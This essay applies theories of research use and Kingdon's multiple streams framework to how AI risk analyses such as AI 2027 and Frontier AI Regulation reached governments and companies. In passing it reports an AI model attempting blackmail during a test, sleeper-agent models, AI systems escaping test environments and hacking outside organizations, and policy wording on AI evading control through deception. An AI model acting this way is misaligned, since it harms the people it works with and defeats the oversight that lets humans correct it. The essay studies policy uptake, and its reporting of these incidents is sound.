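# Why some AI risk analyses are taken up and others ignored: theories of research use and policymaking

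## What it means for an AI risk analysis to be taken up

An AI risk analysis is a report, paper, book, scenario or essay that argues advanced AI could cause serious harm and explains how. Academics, nonprofits, AI company staff and government departments write them. A few have changed what a government or an AI company does, or at least how people there talk about the technology, but most have not. Scholars of health, education and environmental policy have studied the same question in their own fields since the 1970s, so their theories are the natural place to look for an explanation.

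Five well-known examples illustrate the range of AI risk analyses. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could destroy civilization if its goals did not match theirs. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by 26 authors from universities, nonprofits and industry, catalogues how criminals and hostile states could use AI for cyberattacks, physical attacks and propaganda. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out how a government could regulate the most capable general-purpose models before anyone knows whether a given one is dangerous. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of the near future in which an AI company automates its own research and, in one of two endings, loses control of the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit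 and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces human work and judgement.

An official could use these analyses in different ways. Anderljung and colleagues offered three "building blocks" for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report to regulators, and enforcement, which might go as far as licensing. An official persuaded by that paper could hand the list to a drafting team. *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy and describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation", so an official who was worried by it would still need a plan.

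### The stages of uptake

Uptake is any traceable use of an analysis by a government or AI company, from a changed rule to a changed way of describing the problem. Tracing that use is difficult, as *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows. In it, the British Government Office for Science gave civil servants five scenarios for 2030 to test their policies against. In the one called Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work, "misaligned" systems (ones pursuing goals their operators did not intend) pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety because they are racing each other. The plot closely resembles that of *AI 2027*. But the document's long list of references does not include *AI 2027*, and the office had already covered misaligned AI in scenarios it developed in 2023, two years before *AI 2027* came out. The drafters may well have read it, but nobody can count that as uptake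 without a citation, an interview or an early draft.

It helps to break uptake into stages, because each leaves a different kind of trace:

- Noticed: officials or company staff know that the analysis exists. Visitor counts, press coverage and invitations to speak are the usual evidence, though they mostly measure attention from the public.
- Read: someone with influence has gone through it. The evidence is nearly always that person's own word.
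- Cited: an official or company document names it.
- Discussed in official settings: a legislator, minister or company board raises it in a meeting that has some bearing on decisions.
- Written into a rule or company policy: a law, standard or safety framework contains a provision that came from it.
- Carried out: an agency enforces the provision, or a company changes what it does.

An analysis need not go through these stages in order. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025) describes a US House of Representatives hearing in June 2025 at which Representative Neal Dunn asked about two papers from the AI company Anthropic. One reported that Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer during a test. The other concerned "sleeper agents", models that behave normally for a long time before turning harmful. Jack Clark, the company's head of policy and a witness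 at the hearing, tried to reassure Dunn, who replied that he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better". Dunn may not have read either paper, but their findings had still reached official discussion.

*AI 2027* is a good example of an analysis that scores high early on and close to zero later. Very few policy papers get as much early attention. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat on a podcast, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

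In January 2026 Lord Pitkeathley referred in the British House of Lords to "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027" and asked how the government was preparing (Hansard, 2026). The minister, Lord Leong, replied that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, conducts research, builds tools and works with partners abroad. All of this was already under way, and he did not mention AI 2027. Baroness Ritchie later asked for a timetable for legislation on superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, and received a description of the existing approach to regulation.

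The scenario was noticed, read and discussed, but no law or company policy has a clause that anyone can publicly trace to it. That is partly by design, since a forecast contains no clause to copy. In July 2026 the same group published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, the earlier scenario's lead author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it was good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

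*Frontier AI Regulation* has nearly the opposite profile. It is a technical paper with no story to go viral, and several of its proposals resemble what governments then did. A footnote in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a later paper on the same subject, refers readers to it for an overview of possible requirements, alongside the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order came three months after the paper and required developers of the largest models to report to the government, much as the paper had suggested. This overlap does not show that the paper influenced the order. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several think tanks, who had plenty of other ways of reaching officials, and they noted an "increasing recognition" that government oversight was needed, so the paper and the order could both have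 grown out of the same conversations.

A government may adopt a proposal on paper without putting it into practice. Biosecurity specialists have wanted for years to see companies that make custom DNA check each order for dangerous sequences. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentioned such screening, but a year later it was still not mandatory, as the head of the French think tank CeSIA complained in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). The same writer expects that the EU's AI Act could be law and still lead to no meaningful penalties.

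### Accuracy, use and benefit

Whether an analysis is right, whether anyone used it and whether using it did good are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

The later accuracy of *AI 2027* cannot explain why the scenario reached Vice President Vance, who had read it by May 2025, but how credible it looked that spring might. In 2025 a team from the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario, built its own versions and concluded that AI able to outdo the best programmers would arrive later than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario felt farfetched to them. A year later, long after Vance had read it, the company wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality". The scenario's own authors also changed their forecasts, moving towards later dates during 2025 before two of them moved back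 early in 2026.

Benefit is harder to judge, because it depends on what readers took away. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, argues that people broadly received the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China, although its authors were worried about AI that nobody controls. The main evidence is the Vance interview. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. If the White House drew that lesson, uptake may have sped up the race that the authors feared. A more generous reading is that American officials had talked about beating China for a decade before the scenario appeared, and that a vice president who treats a pause as a conceivable option has absorbed at least some of the warning. One podcast answer cannot show which reading is right, and it is no evidence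 of what the administration would have done without the scenario.

Others doubt that raising the alarm helps in general. The CeSIA post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, responds to two such objections. The researcher Richard Ngo holds that raising awareness without concrete proposals can push people into doing what they were warned about, such as founding another AI company; the usual example is OpenAI. The policy analyst Dean Ball fears that governments acting early will lock in bad rules. The post answers that concrete proposals now exist, and that the disagreement with Ball depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Both objections concern the effects of warnings, not whether officials use analyses. A government that acts on an analysis has taken it up, even if the analysis is mistaken or the government acts badly.

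### Why uptake needs a theory

Officials don't have time to read everything researchers write for them and act on the best of it, so why they take up some analyses and not others needs explaining. The CeSIA post tells researchers that "most likely, no one will read your 50-page paper", and it describes a typical encounter as a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities. The post was written by someone who runs an advocacy organization, is asking for more money for advocacy and tells readers to discount accordingly, but its description of an official's day is plausible. It also makes the exceptions more puzzling. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in an August 2026 podcast that *AI 2027* runs to about 50 pages, and the vice president found time for it.

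AI risk analyses can also concern harms that have not happened. Aviation got much of its safety regime after crashes, and the nuclear industry got much of its own after the accident at Three Mile Island. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models then in use did not yet appear to have the severely dangerous capabilities they had in mind, but asked regulators to act on models that could have them. A politician who supports this has to spend money and use up goodwill now to prevent something no voter has seen.

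By the summer of 2026 the danger was less hypothetical. Kevin Frazier, the host of the Lawfare podcast, described incidents that July in which AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organizations. Yet people can still dismiss visible events or draw narrow conclusions from them. The CeSIA post reports that, even after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had alarmed governments with its ability to find security flaws, the question "isn't it just hype?" still came up at meetings in ministers' offices. Those who did take the news seriously worried only about cyberattacks.

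Analyses also compete with each other and with everything else an official hears. The United Nations received 1,534 written submissions for its Global Dialogue on AI governance. CeSIA searched them and found the string "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. These exact-string counts understate the concern, since about 7 percent of the submissions used other words to raise some form of losing control of AI. Still, a paper on AI takeover had to compete with many submissions on other subjects. Face-to-face access is scarcer. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the post quotes. In the Lords exchange, eight peers asked the minister about subjects including military procurement, small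 businesses and social media, and *AI 2027* got half a sentence.

### Starting from the document or from the decision

Two bodies of theory deal with all this, and they begin at opposite ends.

In studies of research use, an investigator picks an analysis, finds out who received, read and cited it, and then asks what those people did or thought differently afterwards. Tracing *AI 2027* from its website to the House of Lords is a rough version of this method. The American scholar Carol Weiss, who did much to establish this field, found that officials "use" research in several quite different senses.

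Researchers who use policy-process theory start from a decision, such as a law or an executive order, and reconstruct how it came about: which events made the problem seem urgent, who had a proposal ready, who lobbied, and who in government was willing to spend effort on it. Research is one of many influences, and may turn out to be a small one. Perry and Uuk (2019) applied such theories to AI in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, arguing that writers on AI risk had said a good deal about which policies to adopt but very little about how governments make them.

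The two approaches can give different answers about the same case. Someone who starts from *Frontier AI Regulation* sees that it proposed reporting requirements in July 2023 and that the president imposed some in October, and will be inclined to credit the paper. Someone who starts from the executive order finds the paper among many other possible influences, including the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Senate hearings in May 2023, the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with leading companies by July, and many memos and meetings. Starting from the paper makes it easy to overrate its influence, because the investigator is looking at only one possible cause. Working back from the decision corrects for that, but it depends on what participants remember and wrote down, and people often can't say where they first met an idea. It also finds only the analyses that got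 as far as a decision, so it misses those that nobody opened.

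## How officials and companies use research: the main theories

By the 1970s the US government was paying for a great deal of social science, and scholars began to ask whether anyone in government used it. Nathan Caplan offered one of the best-known explanations for why officials used so little. He argued in 1979 that researchers and policymakers belong to "two communities" with different languages, values and rewards. He described officials as "action-oriented, practical persons" and social scientists as people concerned with "'pure' science and esoteric issues" (quoted in Newman, Cherney and Head, *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, 2015). If he was right, officials ignore research mainly because researchers have a different culture and write for each other.

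Much of this seems true. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, observes in *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) that researchers like to add complications and put off a conclusion, while politicians want a plain lesson that leads to action. But the council found that the theory did little to explain particular cases. The theory identifies many faults on both sides (researchers are late and technical, officials are hurried and vague about what they want to know) but doesn't show which matter most.

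Newman and his co-authors went further and doubted that the two communities exist. They surveyed 2,084 Australian public servants and interviewed 126. About 61 percent of the survey respondents had drawn on academic research in at least one document in the previous year, although Newman and his co-authors still counted research users as a minority. Officials chose whether to answer, so the figure may not hold for the whole public service. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with two separate communities, and they proposed a spectrum instead, with some officials much closer to academia than others. They also objected that Caplan's followers lump politicians together with civil servants, although the two groups have different jobs and reasons to read.

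The theory fits AI policy even less well. People move between think tanks and the White House, and critics usually complain that researchers and officials are too close. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes such ties between Biden officials and the think tank CSET, but grants that they do not prove CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

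### Weiss's seven models

Caplan treated research use as one thing that happens too rarely. Carol Weiss thought people meant several things by "use", and in a 1979 article she distinguished seven of them. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarizes her article.

In the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development and finally to a product or practice. In this view, knowledge gets used simply because it exists. Weiss thought this was rare in social science, where findings are seldom compelling enough to persuade everyone and do not turn into devices. Some technical work on AI fits the model better because it produces procedures that companies can run, such as a test of whether an AI system can help someone make a weapon.

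In the problem-solving model, officials agree on a goal but need to know how to reach it, so they find an existing study or commission a new one. Most people have this model in mind when they ask whether a report had an impact. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic". Decision-makers rarely have the relevant study to hand, and most commissioned studies, she wrote, "come and go" without visibly affecting policy.

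In the interactive model, researchers, journalists, planners, politicians, aides and interest groups try to make sense of a problem together. Research is one contribution and does not lead directly to a decision. *Frontier AI Regulation* developed through this kind of exchange. Anderljung and colleagues held a workshop on a draft and thanked 35 people for comments, including Jack Clark of Anthropic.

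Weiss's political model applies when people have already taken sides because of their interests or ideology. New evidence will not change their minds, and they use research as ammunition. She did not think this was all bad, because a study that "finds ready-made partisans" is more likely to affect the outcome than one without supporters, provided that all sides have access to it.

In the tactical model, the content of the research hardly matters. An agency under attack can reply that a study is under way, or it can fund academics who will later defend its budget. When Lord Leong was asked about *AI 2027* and what the government was doing, he mentioned the AI Security Institute's research. This was part of an honest answer to the question, though a suspicious peer might have seen it as tactical.

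Weiss considered the enlightenment model the most common. In this model, concepts and general ideas, more than particular findings, spread through the informed public until officials see a problem differently. She had argued in 1977 that officials use research less to find solutions than to "orient themselves to problems". Carrie Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, says she wishes she had read that line sooner.

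In the last model, research is part of a society's intellectual life. Researchers, their funders and policymakers all follow the concerns of the time and influence one another. This could explain why *Frontier AI Regulation* and Biden's executive order look alike, so it has to be ruled out before the resemblance can be used to credit the paper with the order.

### What has to coincide for a study to settle a decision

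Weiss illustrated her doubts about the problem-solving model by listing the conditions that must all be met before a study directly decides a policy. The table applies these conditions to *Frontier AI Regulation* and President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

| Weiss's condition | How the paper fared |
|---|---|
| A well-defined decision | Partly met. The White House announced in July 2023 that it was preparing an order, but the contents were still open. |
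| Officials with the authority to make it | Met. The president could require companies to report under an existing law, the Defense Production Act. |
| An issue that depends partly on information | Met. Which models to cover is partly a technical question. |
| Officials who know what information they need | Unclear. Accounts of the drafting describe text that outsiders supplied, not questions that officials asked. |
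| Research that fits the choice they face | Mostly met. The paper proposed a duty to report, but its authors admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulation. |
| Clear, well-supported and powerful findings | Not met. The paper is an argument about future models, and its authors acknowledged a continuing debate over the risks. |
| Arrival while officials are deciding | Met. The paper appeared in July and the order in October. |
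| Findings that officials can understand | Probably met. A summary sets out the proposals in ordinary language. |
| No conflict with strong political interests | Met at first. Staff of three large developers were among the authors, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. |

The paper falls short most clearly on strength of evidence, the condition researchers tend to care about most, yet the order came anyway. Either Weiss's list is too strict or the paper did not settle the decision. The second is more likely, because the White House had its own reasons to act in 2023 and still needed a workable way to say which companies had to report. Weiss allowed that studies sometimes directly affect "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions", and choosing a reporting threshold was a narrow part of a large decision.

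### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Most later writers use a shorter list of three types. Use is instrumental when research directly changes a specific decision, and conceptual when it changes how people understand a problem without leading to a traceable decision. In symbolic use, people cite research to justify a position they already hold or to delay action. Weiss's problem-solving model describes instrumental use, her enlightenment model describes conceptual use, and her political and tactical models describe forms of symbolic use.

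The categories are hard to apply. The National Research Council notes that the boundaries between them blur, that investigators cannot observe officials' thinking, and that officials themselves probably could not say which kind of use they had made of a study. The categories may also be incomplete. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* describes interviews with state legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin, who often mentioned uses that the main theories seldom or never predict, such as earning colleagues' trust, educating other people and asking better questions. Representative Dunn's questions about Anthropic's blackmail and sleeper-agent papers seem to be an example of the last use, since they changed no decision and nothing suggests that he was defending a position.

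#### Knowledge creep

Instrumental use is rare even among officials who like research. In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), Weiss reported that she and her colleagues had asked 155 senior people in American mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science in reaching decisions. Eleven percent said they never did. Another 22 percent said they didn't use it consciously but thought it affected them, and 10 percent said they used it but could not describe how. Half gave general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Only 7 percent described a specific use, even after probing that Weiss described as "verging on nagging".

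Weiss concluded that research mostly "creeps" into policy. Officials read a study, mix it with what they learn from television, conferences, experience and conversation, and forget where the idea came from. Many of them did not think they made decisions. One said that he decided whether to answer letters. Policies in large organizations often build up from small steps in many offices, without anyone comparing the options and looking for evidence. Weiss called this process decision accretion.

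*Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address by Weiss, described how staff, expert commissions, the press, interest groups and networks of specialists carry ideas to busy people who do not read reports. Politicians pay particular attention to press coverage because they know that colleagues and rivals have seen the same story and will ask about it. Vice President Vance, who connected *AI 2027* with a podcast guest, was unusual in remembering his source. Most officials influenced by a risk analysis would be unable to name it, so interviews will miss much conceptual use. Interviews can also record use that never happened. When Weiss's team asked officials to name a useful study, 72 percent did, but some had simply taken a title off the shelf.

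### Compute thresholds as instrumental use

The training-compute threshold is the best candidate for an AI example of instrumental use. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute generally produces a more capable model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the advantages for regulators: developers can estimate compute before training starts, inspectors can check it afterwards, and small companies and universities fall well below the threshold.

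Anderljung and colleagues suggested in July 2023 that regulators might begin with models trained on more than some very large amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. In October the executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that general-purpose models above 10^25 pose "systemic risk". California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which again uses 10^26. Jack Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that training a model would cost roughly $10 million at the lower threshold and $100 million at the higher, and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

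The matching number is weak evidence that the paper influenced the order, because anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one would probably have picked 10^26, the next power of ten above the largest training runs of the day. The wording is better evidence. The last of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities is "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order defines the models it covers partly by whether they could pose a serious risk by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order's two other examples, helping non-experts with weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks, appear in the same sequence on the paper's list, and the order leaves out only disinformation. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at the phrase about deception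 and obfuscation separately, though both could have taken it from an earlier text.

There is also a plausible route through the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that RAND had helped to draft the order, and cited a Politico report that its staff supplied "substantial" written drafts. RAND's president had acknowledged helping, and a spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. By Cruz's count, the order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress that September. Cruz opposed the order and wanted RAND's part in it to look large, so his count deserves some caution.

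This evidence makes it very likely that people who analyse AI risk shaped the order's text directly, and fairly likely that *Frontier AI Regulation* supplied some of the wording, perhaps indirectly. The case for influence on the other laws is weaker. California's drafters could have copied 10^26 from the federal order without reading the paper, and the EU chose a different number in a negotiation that had begun in 2021. In 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described 10^26 as a standard for extra scrutiny, although the order that first used it was no longer in force.

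### "Loss of control" as conceptual use

The clause about evading human control also reflects a change in what governments consider dangerous. For decades, the idea that people might lose control of AI was discussed mainly by philosophers, computer scientists and novelists. In November 2023, days after the executive order, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England issued a joint declaration that named both deliberate misuse and problems of control as risks. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "loss of control" among the risks that developers of the largest models must assess. SB 53 includes a model evading its developer's control among the possible sources of catastrophe.

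Officials almost certainly got this idea, directly or indirectly, from the body of writing on AI risk, since in 2023 no AI system had done anything of the kind on a serious scale for them to learn from. It is harder to tell which work deserves the credit. Bostrom had made the argument at book length nine years earlier, and Anderljung and colleagues cite seven works for it. An official who first met the idea in a newspaper in 2023 could have been three or four steps removed from any of these works. Weiss would have predicted this, and it means that even a very successful analysis may have no influence that can be traced to it.

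### Risk research as ammunition

Cruz's letter is an example of symbolic use. Its first paragraph describes AI regulation as a new opportunity for the Biden administration to "spy on Americans and restrict speech". Several pages later, the letter quotes an April 2024 RAND paper on generative AI and misinformation. The paper warned of new forms of misuse, noted that a later president could overturn the order, and suggested that the government might set basic requirements for content moderation. It was meant to inform policymakers about a threat, but Cruz presented its warnings as evidence that RAND wanted censorship.

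This attribution is about as safe as any, since the citations are in the letter and the conclusion comes before them. It is unknown whether RAND's work had helped form Cruz's view earlier.

The National Research Council partly defends symbolic use on the grounds that once one side argues from evidence, the other has to answer it, and over time more of the debate concerns evidence. That did not happen here. Cruz treated RAND's authorship as the damaging part and did not dispute what the paper said about misinformation.

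### When the user is a company

Weiss thought that advice to find the key decision-maker and win them over usually failed in government because no such person exists. Companies come closer to having one, since a chief executive can adopt a safety procedure without a vote in a legislature. Instrumental use of research should therefore be easier in companies.

The standard theory of how firms take in outside ideas comes from the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. In 1990 they used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm's staff already know, so a company that does its own research develops new products and also becomes better able to understand other people's discoveries. By this measure, the leading AI developers have a very high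 capacity to absorb risk analyses. They employ people who can follow a technical argument about deception in language models, and in several cases these employees wrote the argument themselves.

The phrase "commercial ends" makes the theory awkward to apply to AI risk research. A company can learn from a paper on dangerous capabilities both what could go wrong and what its next model might be able to do, but only the second has an obvious market. Weiss noticed a similar problem in public programmes. The people running a programme were comfortable with things as they were, so the main users of an evaluation were usually people higher up or elsewhere. An AI company may understand a warning about its products better than any other reader, but also have the most to lose by acting on it.

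The main test is the developers' frontier safety policies, in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anderljung and colleagues proposed most of the elements of these policies in July 2023: tests for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts, fixed rules linking a model's assessed risk to how the company releases it, and reassessment after release. The nonprofit now called METR was promoting a similar scheme that year. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised governments that they would publish such policies.

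The policies and the proposals very likely came from the same small network, but it is hard to tell which way the ideas moved. Companies may have adopted what outsiders proposed, which would fit the dates, or the paper's co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been describing what their employers already planned to do. Outsiders' proposals have more clearly affected the legal status of the policies. The paper called self-regulation "an important first step" that would not be enough without government, and since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain, and they can revise them if they publish the change and their reasons.

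### The case against the enlightenment model

The obvious weakness of Weiss's favourite model is that it can explain any outcome. If a law resembles a paper, a defender of the model can say that the ideas percolated; if no law appears, that they need more time; and if officials have never heard of the paper, that they absorbed its ideas without noticing. The model therefore gives no reason to expect one outcome more than another, and an advocacy group could use it to claim influence over almost any policy it likes.

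Conceptual use does leave traces, and an investigator can say in advance which ones to look for. Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, point out that organizations build research into their procedures, tools and benchmarks, where it continues to have effects after everyone has forgotten the source. They recommend following research forward from publication and studying the groups that might use it, instead of using simple surveys. The phrase about deception and obfuscation is one such trace, because it was distinctive, appeared in the paper first, and might easily never have appeared in an official document. This test works only for ideas with some identifying mark, which the general idea that AI might be dangerous lacks.

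Critics also object that false ideas percolate as easily as true ones, and Weiss largely agreed. She warned that the process could amount to "endarkenment", with sensational studies getting attention while important ones go unread. She described this process but did not recommend it. Opponents provide some protection by looking for each other's mistakes, as legislators expect them to, but only if they have the expertise and a reason to bother.

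Even sound ideas change as they move from research into policy. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI by its possible dangers. The term caught on, but the Seoul commitments define it without mentioning danger, as highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models (*A Frugal AI Framework for India*, 2026).

Compute thresholds have had a similar history. The 2023 paper presented compute as a first approximation and warned that better data and algorithms would also matter. Developers have since found that a model can do more if it spends longer computing each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but only 10^24 in another that computes more while running. Neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one accounted for this. Some of the original caution did survive. *Risk thresholds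 for frontier AI* (2024) found that both governments used compute mainly as a first filter, to decide which models deserved a closer look.

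## Kingdon's multiple streams theory and case studies of AI policy windows

Weiss started with the people who produced research, while John Kingdon, an American political scientist, started with government. In the late 1970s he carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government, mostly specialists in health and transport, and asked why some subjects suddenly drew everyone's attention while others that seemed just as serious made no progress. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) set out what scholars now call the multiple streams framework. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) cites reviews that found hundreds of applications of the framework.

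Kingdon concluded that governments usually respond to a problem with a proposal that already exists, and seldom search for the best answer. Specialists spend years refining proposals they already favour, and wait for a problem or a new government that gives them a reason to put one forward. If he was right, the fate of an AI risk analysis depends heavily on when it appears and whether it contains something an official could adopt, and not only on the quality of its argument.

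### The garbage can model

Kingdon started from a 1972 article by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who had been studying universities. They noticed that people in universities often disagree about goals, understand their own institution poorly, and drift in and out of meetings. They suggested that in an organization like that, an occasion for a decision is like a garbage can. People throw in whatever problems and favourite solutions they have, and the outcome depends on what is in the can at the time. In their computer simulation of the process, the organization often reached decisions without resolving any of the problems in front of it.

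Kingdon thought the federal government was only slightly tidier than this. Herweg and colleagues list the assumptions he carried over. Most policymakers don't know early on which policy they prefer, so a skilful advocate can shape their preferences. Policymakers also have almost no time for any one issue. They face ambiguity, which differs from uncertainty because more information does not reduce it. COVID-19, for example, was a public health, economic and civil rights issue, and more data about the virus could not have shown which it "really" was. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers is ambiguous in the same way, because different people can describe it as a computer crime, a defective product or an early case of people losing control of AI.

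### Three streams

Kingdon pictured three streams of activity that run through government at the same time, mostly without affecting each other.

In the problem stream, people argue about what deserves attention. People in every society put up with conditions they dislike, and a condition becomes a problem only when enough people think the government should do something about it. Officials learn about conditions from indicators such as the unemployment rate, from feedback on existing programmes, and from accidents and crises. Somebody still has to persuade them that a condition is a problem, and what kind of problem it is. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls such people problem brokers. Most people who write about AI risk are mainly problem brokers, as Bostrom was when he wrote *Superintelligence*.

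The policy stream consists of specialists and their proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and analysts at interest groups circulate ideas, criticize them and combine them. Kingdon compared this to natural selection because most ideas die. To survive, a proposal has to be technically feasible, fit the specialists' values and have a tolerable cost. The specialists also have to think that the public would put up with it and that elected politicians might support it.

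These criteria help explain why the compute threshold did so well. It is easy to apply, cheap for the government and painless for small firms. An international halt to AI development, whatever its merits, does badly on most of them because it would require inspectors in rival countries' data centres and a large economic sacrifice.

Surviving proposals then need what Kingdon called "softening up". Advocates publish papers, give speeches and introduce bills that have no chance of passing, so that officials are used to the idea by the time a policy window opens. California's SB 1047 looks like an example, since the governor who vetoed it signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

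The politics stream contains elections, party majorities, interest groups and what officials take to be the national mood. It can change quickly without anyone learning anything new about a problem.

### Windows and coupling

A proposal has a real chance only during a policy window, a short period in which its supporters can attach it to a problem and push it through. Herweg and colleagues state that windows open in the problem stream, because of a crisis or a worsening indicator, or in the politics stream, because of an election or a change in the national mood, but never in the policy stream. This is discouraging for anyone who writes reports, because even an excellent proposal cannot open a window.

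During a window, policy entrepreneurs (people who have invested time and reputation in a proposal) try to join their proposal to the problem. Kingdon called this coupling. The advocates of urban mass transit he studied had offered largely the same proposal as a solution to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and then to the energy shortage, as each became the main concern.

Kingdon's original theory ends when a proposal is up for serious decision. Later scholars added a second stage, in which an elected politician has to build a majority through concessions, package deals and sometimes manipulation. Many proposals fail at this stage. Windows can also close because officials think they have dealt with the problem, because they tried and failed, because the people in charge changed, or because nobody had a proposal ready.

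Kingdon also found that presidents, prominent legislators and the media have the most effect on which subjects get attention. Academics, career officials and staff, whom he called the hidden cluster, have more effect on which options are considered for dealing with those subjects. An AI researcher should therefore expect to have more influence over the text of a bill than over whether Congress takes up AI.

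### Birkland on focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the accidents and disasters that open policy windows. *After Disaster* (1997) defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, concentrated in one place or group, and known to officials and the public at about the same time. The last condition matters because it gives officials and industry no chance to prepare their account of the event before the public learns of it.

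Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using records such as congressional testimony. He found that an event's effect depended partly on whether a group was ready to use it to push for policy change. Scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes had organized to press for preventive measures, and each new earthquake gave them an opportunity to do so. Hurricanes did at least as much damage but had no comparable group behind them, so Congress mostly discussed relief.

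### What the theory predicts for an AI risk analysis

Kingdon distinguished the government's agenda, the subjects officials are taking seriously, from its decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects about to get a decision. A problem can reach the first without a solution, but it is much less likely to reach the second unless someone has paired it with a workable proposal and the politics are favourable. An AI risk analysis that names a problem but offers no such proposal is therefore likely to get attention without leading to policy.

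*AI 2027* fits Kingdon's theory well. A vice president read it and a British peer asked a minister about it, but it contained nothing that either could have enacted. *Frontier AI Regulation* listed regulatory measures and appeared about seven months after ChatGPT's release had made AI a political subject. Less than four months later, an executive order included something similar to these measures. *Gradual Disempowerment* should be the hardest to get taken up, because the process it describes has no sudden harm and so might never produce a focusing event. Under the theory, its best chance would come from an indicator, a regularly published number that measures how much influence people are losing to machines. Perry and Uuk suggested in 2019 that AI governance researchers draw up lists of politically salient indicators of this kind.

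Applying Kingdon's theory to *AI 2027* does not test the theory, because anyone doing so today already knows what happened to the scenario. A fair test would require sorting many analyses by whether they contain a workable proposal, before anyone knows which ones officials will use.

### AI policy before the first big incident

The earliest applications of the theory to AI were calls for further work. In 2019, Perry and Uuk proposed a new field, "AI policymaking strategy", to study how the policymaking process limits and distorts proposals for reducing AI risk. Their essay draws on the main texts of several policy theories and presents no data. It borrows a useful point from the political scientist Theodore Lowi, that the type of policy determines the type of political fight. By this reasoning, a basic income to cushion the effects of automation would move a lot of money between classes and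 set off a national argument, whereas safety standards for AI developers would mostly concern regulators, experts and the companies themselves. The prediction about safety standards held until about 2023 but looks wrong now. Perry and Uuk also describe entrepreneurs as opening a window by joining the streams, but in Kingdon's theory the window opens first and entrepreneurs must be ready to use it.

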